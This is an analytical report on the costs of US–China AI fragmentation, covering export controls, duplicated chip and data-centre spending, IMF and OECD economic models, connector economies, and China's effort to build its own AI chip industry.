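# The Costs of a Divided AI World: Duplicated Infrastructure, Weaker Cybersecurity and Slower Safety Research

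## What AI fragmentation is and where its costs arise

AI fragmentation is the division of the technology, markets and research communities behind artificial intelligence (AI) into parts that do not freely exchange goods, models, data or findings. At the end of 2026, the main division is between the United States and China. Both governments use export controls, which require a licence before a technology goes to foreigners, and both want domestic or allied substitutes for what they now buy from each other. Governments in Europe, the Gulf and parts of Asia are also paying for "sovereign AI", meaning systems they can run without permission from either country. The number of state-backed AI projects outside the US and China grew fivefold between 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate from the Washington think tank CNAS reported by GZERO Media.

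This kind of separation has drawbacks, but also benefits that governments have reason to want. The size of each depends on which part of the technology has split, because some parts cross borders far more easily than others.

### The AI stack and where it divides

An AI service depends on several layers, known together as the AI stack. Power stations supply electricity to specialised chips, which use it to perform computation. Data centres house thousands of these chips, and cloud software lets customers rent their processing power, or compute. Developers use compute once to train a model and then continually to run it for users, who mostly reach it through an application such as a chatbot.

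In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) used market shares to score the US, China and a group of US partners (the EU, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and others) from 0 to 4 at each of eight layers. Six of the layers appear below; the other two are network equipment and connected devices.

| Layer | US | US partners | China | What crosses the US–China border |
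|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3.0 | Rare earths, under Chinese licence |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.6 | Very little |
| Chips | 0.7 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Older chips; the US restricts the best ones |
| Data centres and cloud | 3.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | Some rented compute |
| Models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | Any model whose developer publishes it |
| Applications | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Some; Chinese apps serve mostly Chinese users |

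The division is sharpest in chips. Natalucci and Rebucci (2026) show that no country makes an advanced chip alone. The Dutch firm ASML has a near-monopoly on the machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on German optics and lasers. Japanese firms lead in materials and wafer processing. Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced processors, and two South Korean firms dominate memory. Almost all of this supply chain is in the US and its partner countries, which is why American controls are effective. Since 2020 Chinese designers have progressively lost access to foreign factories for AI chips, and Goujon and colleagues estimate that TSMC's most advanced capacity is more than 11 times that of Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC.

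The newest estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection by the research group Epoch AI, is from October 2026. It puts 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, put the US share at about three-quarters and China's at 15%. That estimate measured the performance of computing clusters rather than the flow of chips, so China's lower share in the newer one may reflect the method more than any real decline. Five American companies owned about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, regardless of where the machines were located.

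Models are much less divided. The strongest American ones are mostly closed, meaning that users reach them over the internet and the developer can cut off access. Chinese developers have concentrated on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own machines. One attraction, according to Goujon and colleagues, is that nobody can revoke access to a model the user already has. Open models are only modestly worse. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts their lag behind closed models at about four months, and Goujon and colleagues found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

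Governments have begun to organise around these layers. Pax Silica is an American-led declaration on securing minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. Seven countries signed it in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Pax Silica Timeline* (2026). The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, is a standing body that China set up with 29 countries in Shanghai in July 2026 and promotes to the Global South. Europe's sovereignty programme, a package of laws and spending plans from June 2026, is meant to build up the EU's own chips, models and cloud computing.

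These groupings are looser than the word "bloc" suggests. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in the same month that it unveiled its plan for autonomy (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, the declaration is not binding and adds no new chip policy. But the pressure on countries to choose between groupings is growing. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) already describes Pax Silica and WAICO as competing world orders. Washington has reportedly told countries that signed a related American statement on AI that they cannot belong to both.

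### Why governments separate

Military use is the oldest of the reasons. A model that writes office software may also help steer drones or break into networks, and in 2026 the American company Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find and exploit unknown software flaws at scale. A government that expects a rival to use such tools against it has a motive to slow the rival's access to the chips used to train them. There is some evidence that this works. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gap with the US is mainly in compute, and that the gaps in talent, models and applications follow from it.

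Espionage is a related worry. AI is moving into factories, vehicles and power grids through connected sensors and devices, and their suppliers may be able to collect data from them or interfere with them. Goujon and colleagues consider this exposure inherent in the technology, so they favour trusted-network standards that would keep Chinese equipment out of allied infrastructure.

Fear of coercion also plays a part, and both China and the US have given grounds for it. García-Herrero and Dutta (2026), in *Programmable Sovereignty*, list three episodes within eighteen months: China's new controls on rare earths, its decision to block Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus, and the June 2026 US order that led to Anthropic withdrawing two models worldwide. The rare-earth rules of October 2025 would have required a Chinese licence for foreign-made products containing as little as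 0.1% of certain Chinese elements, but Beijing postponed them for a year under a trade truce. China fears coercion too. Foreign firms still hold about three-quarters of its market for chipmaking tools, and a bill before the US Congress in the summer of 2026 would have pressed Dutch and Japanese suppliers to stop servicing machines already installed there, which would slowly fail without service.

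Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, adds a motive that has less to do with rival states. A handful of private firms control advanced chips, cloud computing and the leading models, and they decide who gets access and on what terms. Trade rules written to constrain governments have little effect on these firms. So states form what Weymouth calls techno-blocs, alliances that include the firms and offer them energy, capital or market access in exchange for influence over the technology.

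Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put the resulting choice into a small model. A country picks a level of openness O between 0 (isolation) and 1 (full participation). Openness brings benefits that taper off, g ln(1 + kO), and exposure to foreign pressure that grows in a straight line, pO. The planner gives the benefits a weight of (1 − α), where α is the importance attached to sovereignty, and multiplies the exposure by λ, the country's sensitivity to risk. The best level is where one more step of openness adds as much benefit as risk:

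(1 − α) · gk / (1 + kO) = λp, which gives O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k.

When p or λ rises, the best O falls. Singh and Sengupta chose these curves for simplicity and did not estimate them from data, so the model cannot be used to determine how open any country should be. It does imply that a government that sees its neighbour cut off will raise its estimate of p and close up further, even if nobody has threatened it.

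### Three channels of cost

The first cost of fragmentation is duplicated development spending. Designing a chip, writing its software or training a model is a fixed cost, which the developer pays once however many people use the result. If a product costs $10 billion to develop and one billion people use it, the cost is $10 per person. If those people are split into two blocs of 500 million that each develop their own version, the cost rises to $20 per person and total spending doubles to $20 billion.

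When blocs differ in size, the smaller one bears more of the loss. If one bloc has 900 million people and the other has 100 million, the large bloc pays about $11 per person and the small one pays $100. The average is still $20, but the small bloc bears nine-tenths of the extra spending.

Real cases differ from this example, mostly in ways that make the loss smaller. Only the fixed cost doubles, so if running the service costs another $30 per user, the total rises from $40 to $50, or 25%. The second bloc may also spend less on development by studying what the first has published. Open markets also duplicate a good deal of work. Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026) points out that Amazon, Google and Meta have all designed their own AI chips alongside those of Nvidia, the market leader. If five developers already compete for the same billion users, a border that leads to a sixth adds 20% to total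 development costs.

Competition can also be worth paying for. Bruegel cites margins of 70 to 80% on Nvidia's chips, so buyers today pay far more than a fair share of the design cost. A second supplier might lower that price, but only for customers who are free to buy from it, which a hard border prevents.

It is important to distinguish duplicated spending from spending that would happen anyway. A second chip design, a second set of programming tools and a second training run for a model of the same ability are duplicates, but most data centres are not. Goujon and colleagues estimate that companies have announced nearly 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in India since 2025. AI for Indian users has to run somewhere, so a data centre in Tamil Nadu largely replaces one in Virginia. The cost of separation is the extra expense of the local data centre, which can come from more expensive power,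 less efficient chips, or capacity left unused because the law restricts it to one country's users. Chip factories are partly duplicates, since the world needs the capacity but small factories make more expensive chips. Headline totals for national AI programmes usually combine all this spending and so overstate the waste.

Fragmentation also weakens defence against cyberattack. Finding a software flaw is like a fixed cost, because once one defender has found it, telling another costs almost nothing. Computers on both sides of a political border often run the same programs, so when defenders on one side keep a finding to themselves, people on the other side stay exposed until somebody there finds the flaw again. An attacker may find it first, causing a break-in on top of the duplicated search. Full openness is the wrong standard for comparison, however, because details released before a fix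 exists also help attackers.

The third channel is the separation of researchers. A laboratory that cannot read another's work, visit it or hire from it either repeats its experiments, which wastes money, or never thinks of them, a loss that no budget records. These losses are the hardest to price. They may matter most in AI safety research, where a failure that one group already understands can harm people who never heard of the finding.

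### Why hardware splits and software leaks

Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, argues in a commentary for Caixin Global that AI is heading for an asymmetric split. China's filters and national data rules divided the internet at the surface, but the underlying network stayed whole because a network is worth more the further it reaches. She argues that AI need not follow that pattern, and that whether a layer splits depends on whether somebody can control it.

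García-Herrero argues that chips can be controlled but models cannot. Few firms can make chips, and officials can count and stop them because they are physical objects. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and policing its use would mean watching every developer. Closing access to proprietary models doesn't contain their capabilities either, because a rival can train a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers, a technique called distillation that leaves almost no trace. So the world gets two chip industries, two sets of standards and duplicated infrastructure, while software still crosses between the two sides. She calls this the worst of both arrangements because both sides pay for the division and neither gets the security that was supposed to justify it.

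The argument is persuasive about direction but a little oversimplified at both ends. Chips are also smuggled across the border. Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had moved the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be roughly a third of China's compute, and it excludes the cloud capacity that Chinese customers rent abroad, which US rules generally allow. Still, the gap between 72% and 10% is wide, so the hardware border clearly holds back a great deal.

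A border that delays the spread of AI models by months is different from no border at all. Goujon and colleagues expected China to field a model as capable as Mythos within months of the original. If defenders use those months to repair the flaws that such a model can find, the delay protects them. A downloaded model also needs chips to run on, so a country short of chips can copy the best model in the world and still be unable to offer it to everyone. Leaks therefore weaken the protection but do not remove it. Whether the remaining protection justifies the cost depends on how long the delay lasts and how people use it.

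### Four questions for each case

Arguments about fragmentation often go wrong by quoting a cost without its counterpart. Four questions help to keep the two together.

1. What does the separation duplicate, or what do people lose by it? A second chip design shows up in company accounts. A software flaw that stays open for another month, or a joint experiment that never happens, does not.
2. Compared with what? One open world market is the usual benchmark, and few people expect it. Researchers at Brookings (2026) concluded that owning the full stack is out of reach for almost any country, and proposed "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer and spreads them over several suppliers. Shared European computing looks wasteful beside a borderless market and thrifty beside 27 national schemes.
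3. Who pays? Taxpayers may bear the cost, or customers, or a third country. Singapore, a founding signatory of Pax Silica, had an assurance in May 2026 that membership did not mean choosing between the US and China. According to García-Herrero, a letter in August told it to choose.
4. What does the separation buy? Often it is a kind of insurance. Suppose a home-grown fallback costs an extra $10 a head, and a sudden loss of foreign AI would cost $200 a head. The fallback is worth having if the chance of a cut-off during its lifetime is above 5%, provided that it works on the day.

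## Economic models of a world split into technology blocs

Economists estimate the cost of division with a model in which firms in many countries buy from one another, hire workers and invest. They adjust the model until it reproduces real data on production and trade. Then they raise the barriers between groups of countries and let prices and trade settle again. The estimated cost is the difference in output between the divided and undivided worlds, as a share of GDP (the value of everything an economy produces in a year).

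The barriers in these models are usually non-tariff ones, such as licences, bans and security rules, which make trade more expensive without raising tax revenue. Economists have to decide which countries form a bloc, which goods the barriers cover and how high the barriers are. Much of the disagreement between published estimates comes from those choices.

### Four ways a border lowers output

A split first makes inputs more expensive. A country that stops buying from its cheapest supplier either pays more to a friendlier one or makes the product itself. If imported components make up 5% of a manufacturer's costs and their price rises by 40%, its total costs rise by 2%, and it passes part of the increase on to its customers.

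Markets also shrink. An exporter that loses its customers across the border spreads its fixed costs over fewer sales, and some firms stop exporting or close. The remaining firms invest and hire less, and their workers spend less in the domestic economy.

Labour and capital then move to industries where they produce less, which economists call misallocation. A country that is good at making cars and bad at making chips has to move engineers from car factories to chip factories. Everybody may still have a job, but output per worker falls.

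Technology blocs do their slowest economic damage by restricting the spread of knowledge. Research in one country makes producers in others more productive because they read the patents, buy the machines and copy the methods, a benefit economists call a knowledge spillover. Blocking these spillovers does little harm in the first year, but the losses accumulate.

### The IMF's 2021 estimate

Cerdeiro, Eugster and colleagues (2021), in *Sizing Up the Effects of Technological Decoupling*, combined these channels in one model for the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They raised non-tariff barriers until trade in high-tech goods between rivals had fallen by at least 95%. This required doubling the barriers on transport equipment and quadrupling them on electronics, because buyers find it harder to replace foreign electronics.

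They simulated three splits: China against the United States, China against the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), and a three-way division between China, the US and Germany, with Germany standing in for a European technology hub. They ran each split twice, once with the remaining countries free to trade with every hub and once with each country required to join the hub it already traded with most. The table gives their results for misallocation alone, as the percentage change in long-run output.

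| Split | Other countries | China | US | Germany | South Korea | Malaysia | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China–US | Free to trade | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.0 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| China–US | Must take sides | −1.4 | −0.7 | −3.3 | −2.0 | −1.5 | +0.8 |
| China–OECD | Free to trade | −2.8 | −0.3 | −0.9 | −2.9 | +4.4 | +0.3 |
| China–OECD | Must take sides | −3.9 | −0.3 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.5 | +0.3 |
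| China–US–Germany | Free to trade | −0.9 | −0.4 | −2.0 | +0.5 | +1.1 | +0.6 |
| China–US–Germany | Must take sides | −2.0 | −0.9 | −2.7 | −2.3 | −2.1 | +1.2 |

The US loses less than 1% in every row because it trades little relative to its size. China fares worst when the whole OECD sides against it, since only a handful of small countries trade more with China than with the OECD. When China and the OECD split, Malaysia gains 4.4% as a go-between if it can trade freely with both, but loses 0.5% if it has to choose a side. Mexico gains even when it has to choose, because it does most of its trade with the US and faces less competition there.

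For the knowledge channel, Cerdeiro and colleagues estimated a statistical relationship across countries, industries and years:

ln P = D + γ ln R(home) + μ ln R(foreign)

P is an industry's output per worker, and D captures anything that affects a whole country in a given year. R(home) is the industry's accumulated research spending at home. R(foreign) is the same spending in other leading countries, weighted by how accessible each country's knowledge is, as predicted from patent citations, distance and language. The coefficient μ measures how much foreign research raises productivity. Between 2000 and 2013, foreign research added roughly 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth in each of the leading countries, with the US and Japan as the largest sources.

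The researchers then assumed that spillovers across the new border would stop for eight years and that growth would recover over the following three. Suppose a country gets 0.45 percentage points of growth a year from foreign research, a third of it from the other bloc. After eight years, its trading industries are about 1.2% less productive than they would have been. They never catch up, because growth returns to its old rate but doesn't exceed it.

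Losses from trade, misallocation and knowledge together come to around 5% of GDP for many economies. For the US, in the China–US split where others take sides, knowledge losses are the largest of the three. They are also the least well supported estimates. Cerdeiro and colleagues had to scale down China's research figures because the raw numbers implied implausibly large effects, and zero spillover for eight years is an extreme assumption for AI, where published papers and open-weight models keep crossing the border. However, AI moves faster than the industries behind those estimates, so a year without access may cause larger losses than it did in 2010.

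The paper leaves out foreign direct investment, services that companies provide through local branches, and the industrial policies a government might adopt to replace what it lost. It also leaves out the cost of incompatible standards, which would make a split harder to reverse. The incomplete coverage of services matters most for AI, since cloud computing and access to closed models are both services.

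### Where the range of 0.2% to 7% comes from

The most widely quoted figures come from an IMF survey, *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism* (Aiyar, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which puts the cost of trade fragmentation at between 0.2% and 7% of world output. With technological decoupling, the loss could reach 8% to 12% in some countries. The IMF's *The High Cost of Global Economic Fragmentation* converts the 7% into about $7.4 trillion, the combined size of the French and German economies.

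Both ends of the first range come from one study by Bolhuis, Chen and Kett, which Aiyar and colleagues summarise. In that study, partial restrictions between blocs cost 0.2% to 1% of world output, while a split into two blocs with no trade between them costs 1.9% to 6.9%. The severity of the split therefore explains much of the range. The rest comes from the trade elasticity, which measures how readily buyers switch suppliers when the cost of trading changes.

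A simple textbook trade model shows how strong that parameter is. If a country spends a share λ of its income on its own products and the trade elasticity is ε, then closing its borders completely lowers real income by

1 − λ^(1/ε)

Under the same policy, a country that buys 80% of what it uses from domestic producers loses about 4.4% when ε is 5 and about 8.5% when ε is 2.5. Cerdeiro and colleagues used values close to both in their 2021 paper, 2.6 for electronics and 5 for services. Elasticities are also smaller in the short run, because finding and approving new suppliers takes time, so a split can cost more early on than in the long run.

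The 8% to 12% loss is for the worst-hit countries only, so it does not raise the upper end of the range for world losses. The 12% estimate comes from Goes and Bekkers (2022), who modelled how knowledge spreads between countries under full technological decoupling. With very limited decoupling, the same model gives losses as low as 0.4% for some countries.

Later IMF work looked at milder policies. *The Price of De-Risking* (Cerdeiro, Kamali and colleagues, 2024) examines what would happen if China and the OECD countries undid the previous two decades of integration, either by buying less from each other and more from friendly countries (friend-shoring) or by producing more at home (reshoring). Friend-shoring costs 0.4% to 1.8% of world GDP in the long run, and reshoring costs 4.5%. Small open economies lose more than 10% under reshoring.

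That is only partly an argument for blocs over national self-sufficiency, because the reshoring scenario also moves far more trade, worth 2.7% of world GDP against almost 1% for friend-shoring. Per dollar of trade redirected, reshoring costs about $1.70 and friend-shoring between $0.40 and $1.80, so friend-shoring could cost as much as reshoring if it goes badly.

Estimates of the damage so far are much smaller. The consultancy NERA modelled the effects of current policy for the World Economic Forum's 2026 report on fragmentation and found a cost of $213 billion to $307 billion. Its worst case, a full economic break between East and West, would cost $6.9 trillion, or 6.4% of world output according to OMFIF's *Where fragmentation bites hardest, growth comes cheapest* (2026). By the same measure, the barriers already in place cost 0.2% to 0.3% of world output. That is near the bottom of the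 IMF's range, and the 7% estimate is for a break that has not happened.

### Models that include AI

None of those models includes AI as a separate technology. Estimating the cost of losing access to AI first requires an estimate of what it is worth when everyone has access. In the model by Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), also at the IMF, a country's gain from AI depends on how many of its industries AI can affect, how well prepared it is to use AI, and whether it has access to the necessary data and technology. With no restrictions on AI technology, world GDP rises over ten years by nearly 4% if AI raises productivity strongly and by 1.3% if it does so weakly, according to an account of IMF modelling published by RIETI, a Japanese research institute.

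These estimates put a rough ceiling of 1.3% to 4% of world GDP on the losses from slower adoption, since a country that loses access to AI cannot forgo more than AI would have given it. The losses would be much smaller in practice because a split world would still use a great deal of AI. Any duplicated spending would be an additional cost. AI systems have improved greatly since 2025, and if their productivity effects turn out to be several times larger than forecast, the ceiling will be too. The evidence is mixed so far. The IMF's October 2026 outlook, as reported in IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026), found large gains on specific tasks and modest ones in economy-wide data.

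Part of the gain from AI comes through trade. The OECD paper *AI meets trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI will add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country. Countries that adopt AI slowly still benefit, because they can import goods and services that AI has made cheaper elsewhere. Barriers between blocs would cut off some of those imports as well as the technology itself, and countries with little AI of their own rely on those imports most.

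Toledo and Montes-Rojas (2026), in *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation and Artificial Intelligence*, put AI and fragmentation into one model. They treat AI as a special kind of capital, made up of chips, data centres and trained models, which countries trade across borders. A household that holds an amount b of foreign assets pays a cost of (κ/2)b², and κ rises with political distance:

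κ = κ̄(1 + γG)

G is the political distance between two countries, from 0 for close allies to 1 for complete opponents, κ̄ is the cost of investing in an ally, and γ measures how strongly distance adds to that cost. As G rises, less capital flows to the countries that could use it best, AI equipment costs them more, and firms near their borrowing limits cut investment and jobs. These effects reinforce one another, so doubling the political distance more than doubles the loss. The losses are larger for poorer households and for countries behind in AI.

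The model's most important assumption is how easily AI can replace workers. Raising that parameter by 10% raises the loss by about 8.5%. Studies of earlier computer technology put the parameter between 0.5 and 0.8, which means that machines and workers mostly complemented each other, but it may be well above 1 for tasks that AI can automate. Toledo and Montes-Rojas test values up to 2.5. They also incorrectly place advanced chip packaging in the Netherlands. The error does not enter their equations, but their paper is more reliable on the economic mechanism than on the chip industry.

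### Connector economies

*AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) is the 2026 study that bears most directly on AI. It starts from the fact that a few economies make frontier AI, while others gain by supplying components or using the technology. Fragmentation slows the spread of AI by raising trade costs, restricting flows of technology and data, splitting digital services, and reducing cross-border investment and collaboration. The 2021 model covered trade costs and some of the restrictions on flows. The 2026 study adds data rules and digital services, which suit AI much better than a ban on electronics.

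In these models, some countries can end up better off than they would be without fragmentation. These "connector" economies keep trade and technology links with several partners and pick up business that the blocs no longer do directly with each other. For example, if the split shrinks world trade in AI goods from 100 to 90 while a connector's share grows from 5% to 7%, the connector's trade rises from 5 to 6.3.

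The study finds that links with all the major technology hubs would cushion the damage in the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan and Pakistan. But location alone would not be enough, and these countries would also have to reduce trade costs on AI goods, prepare their workers and institutions to use AI, and build some capacity of their own.

Some evidence suggests that connectors exist outside the models. *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and “Connector” Countries* defines them as countries whose partners come from across the ideological spectrum. It finds that they tend to be more open and financially developed, and that higher tariffs are associated with fewer such links. *Connector Economies in a Fragmenting World* (2025) compares investment flows before and after Russia invaded Ukraine in early 2022. Direct investment between politically distant blocs fell by 30% relative to investment within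 blocs, while investment in connectors kept pace with investment within blocs. These findings cover investment in general, and a country that attracts rerouted manufacturing may never get a data centre.

It is less certain how long the advantage lasts. In the model of Toledo and Montes-Rojas, the gain from being a connector peaks at moderate fragmentation and fades as the blocs approach a complete break. NERA's results follow a similar pattern. Under current policy, fragmentation costs neutral countries about 0.1 percentage points of growth and the West 0.3 to 0.4. In the worst case, according to OMFIF, the countries furthest from the big blocs lose 10.7% of output, against 6.4% for the world. Cerdeiro and colleagues (2024) found that friend-shoring gave third countries no significant boost, because the blocs they sell to were shrinking.

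These results are consistent because the models make different assumptions about what third countries can do. Third countries gain when both blocs still trade with them and the blocs' own economies stay fairly healthy. They lose when a bloc makes them choose a side, as Washington has reportedly begun to do with Singapore, or when the split is deep enough to weaken their customers' economies. A connector strategy therefore depends on the division staying partial.

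### The price of self-sufficiency and closed data

Several Asian governments are considering whether to go further and own the whole AI stack. Oxford Economics' *The economics of sovereign AI* (2026) tries to estimate what that would cost in the Asia-Pacific region. The AI Adoption Initiative, a network of AI policy experts that promotes wider use of AI, commissioned the study. The report compares five levels of restriction, from a light approach that keeps access to global cloud providers to a requirement that the whole stack be domestically owned.

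Mohanty, in *Why full AI self-sufficiency would hold Asia Pacific back*, estimates that the strictest level of self-sufficiency would cost Japan an extra $149.7 billion in direct spending between 2025 and 2035 (about 0.3% of its GDP over the period), India $102.5 billion (0.2%) and Singapore $29.1 billion (0.4%). Companies would also adopt AI three to five years later, and adoption would then stay on a lower path, reducing GDP by $58.2 billion in Japan and $54.7 billion in India by 2035.

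Henry Worthington, the firm's managing director, told Computer Weekly (*Strict sovereign AI policies could cost APAC economies billions*) that delayed adoption probably causes more of the GDP loss than construction does. Yet Japan's direct cost is more than two and a half times its opportunity cost. Both statements can be true because part of the money spent on a Japanese data centre counts towards Japanese GDP, even if a foreign provider would have done the job for less. The two figures therefore measure different things, and adding them would overstate the fall in output.

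The choice of scenario matters at least as much as the sponsor. Few governments are planning a fully domestic stack, and the report's headline numbers are of little use for judging milder policies. The model also excludes China, which Worthington regards as too large for other countries to copy, but China is the region's clearest case of a separate stack and the example most likely to complicate the finding.

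Rules that keep data within a country can also keep out foreign AI services, which often send users' data to data centres abroad. The OECD's *Economic implications of data regulation*, written with the World Trade Organization (WTO) and published in February 2025, estimates the effects of several sets of data rules. According to ITIF's *Data flow data storage prohibitions could have sizeable impact on global GDP* (2025), the study combined a survey of businesses with statistical estimates and the WTO's model of world trade.

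If every country restricted its data flows, world GDP would fall by 4.5% and exports by 8.5%. If every country dropped its rules, GDP would still fall by nearly 1%, because trade would get cheaper but people would trust it less. Open flows with safeguards would give the best result, raising GDP by 1.77%. Requiring companies to store a copy of their data at home, while letting the data travel, would lower GDP by less than 0.1%.

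That ranking depends on the OECD study counting trust as a benefit of regulation, which is unusual among these estimates. If the model left trust out, a world with no rules would look best because its trade costs are lowest. The estimated loss also depends on the benchmark. Splitting data rules along geopolitical lines would cost just over 1% of GDP, far less than if every country closed up, because data rules are already fragmented. An estimate that starts from today's divided world will find a smaller loss than one that starts from a borderless world.

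### Why a trade figure is not an AI figure

The IMF's 7% figure comes from a worst case that ends all trade between two blocs, including food, fuel and clothing, so it is not an estimate of the cost of splitting AI alone. Even the 2021 paper on technology counts cars, trains and aircraft as high-tech, while leaving out services. Most of the trade removed in these models has nothing to do with AI, and the models omit some of what AI depends on.

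Average elasticities can also understate the losses, because trade in AI hardware has far fewer suppliers than trade in general. According to IMF figures from October 2026, reported by IANS, Taiwan and South Korea supply 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware, and the US and China account for more than 75% of net imports. A buyer who loses access to TSMC has almost no alternative. The sector has also grown too quickly for older data to describe it. World trade grew by 8.3% between 2023 and 2025, but would have grown by about 4.6% without AI products, according to Daily Sabah's *World leaders weigh on AI's role as driver of growth, its risks*.

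The 2024 IMF paper comes closest to an estimate for chips. It finds that the median Chinese semiconductor product is about a third lower in quality than the median OECD one. If the two sides stopped selling each other chips, the average quality of the chips China uses would fall by about 5%, and the OECD's would not fall at all. But the calculation assumes that each side can easily buy good substitutes from the rest of the world. Taiwan is not in the OECD, so China could in principle still buy chips there. American export controls work by closing that route, so 5% is almost certainly too low for the chips that train AI.

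The models also leave out any benefits of separation. Cerdeiro and colleagues noted in 2021 that nearly every economy loses in their scenarios, and took this as a sign that the motives for decoupling are mostly non-economic. A government that cuts a military rival's access to chips does not expect this to raise GDP. In *The world's superpowers are scrambling for an edge*, IMF economist Gourinchas describes choke points in energy, minerals and chips as real sources of leverage. Countries try to insulate themselves, which pushes others to do the same. The models instead fix the barriers in advance and include no retaliation beyond what each scenario specifies. They estimate the cost of each scenario but not its probability.

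By a rough calculation, a fully domestic AI stack would be worth its cost to Singapore as insurance only if the chance of losing access to foreign AI within eleven years were above 44%. The stack's extra direct cost of 0.4% of GDP a year would add up to about 4.4% of one year's output over that period. The calculation assumes that a cut-off would cost the country 10% of a year's output and that the stack would prevent all of that loss. A fallback for essential services that cost a tenth as much and prevented half the loss would break even at about 9%. A better estimate of the loss from a cut-off would be more useful to Singapore than another estimate of the cost of a complete split.

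## China's separate chips and software for AI

China is building its own AI chip industry, including processors, factories, memory, networking and programming tools, although foreign suppliers already offer better versions of nearly all of these. No other case comes as close to duplicating a whole layer of AI infrastructure. It happened because the United States stopped sales of the best chips to China, and the Chinese government later rejected many of the chips that the United States still allowed.

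### How the market closed from both sides

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022. Over the next two years it changed the performance limits and added more tools and Chinese firms to its lists. In December 2024 it tightened controls on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to AI chips. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the limits on exports to China, but Washington banned the H20 too in April 2025, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts.

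The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is much more powerful than the H20 but two generations older than Nvidia's newest chip. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), the conditions included a 25% tariff, testing in the US, and a cap on shipments at half the number sold to American customers.

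By then Beijing was steering buyers towards domestic chips. In early November 2026 about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Later that month Nvidia stopped shipping them to China and gave no reason.

Chinese firms could still rent foreign chips. Overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of the AI compute available to them, an analyst at Hutong Research estimates in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now restricts this too. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of compute, equal to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected the compute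 that Chinese firms rent abroad to grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls, a figure he quotes when arguing against them. The Hutong analyst puts its share at 55% in 2025. In the first half of 2026 it fell to 34% of shipments, with Huawei at 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC, reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei nearly doubled its shipments to 572,000. Huawei's leadership says its Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China. IDC's figures contradict this, even though they count fast and slow chips equally, which favors Huawei.

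### What China has to build again

Chip design is the clearest example of duplication, and China is paying for it several times over. Huawei, the e-commerce company Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the specialist firm Cambricon all have their own AI processors, and smaller companies such as MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX design them too. Cambricon also has its own instruction set, the basic commands a chip can carry out. Some of this duplication would have happened in an open market, as it has among American cloud companies.

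Manufacturing is harder to copy. ASML cannot sell China its most advanced machines, so SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to use older ones and expose each layer several times to print fine detail. Each extra exposure takes time and can introduce errors, which lower the yield, the share of chips that work. Goujon and colleagues judge that SMIC cannot move beyond the 7-nanometre generation without losing significant yield, while TSMC and Samsung are shifting most of their capacity to 2 nanometres and below.

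Goujon and colleagues estimate how many Huawei AI chips China could produce in 2027. If a quarter of the country's 7-nanometre capacity goes to these chips and yields are poor, there will be enough processors for about 1.2 million. If half the capacity goes to them and the yield is 50%, output could pass 6 million. Output is proportional to both capacity and yield, so the low case implies a yield of at most about 20%. Nvidia shipped 6 million Blackwell chips, each much faster than Huawei's, in the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025.

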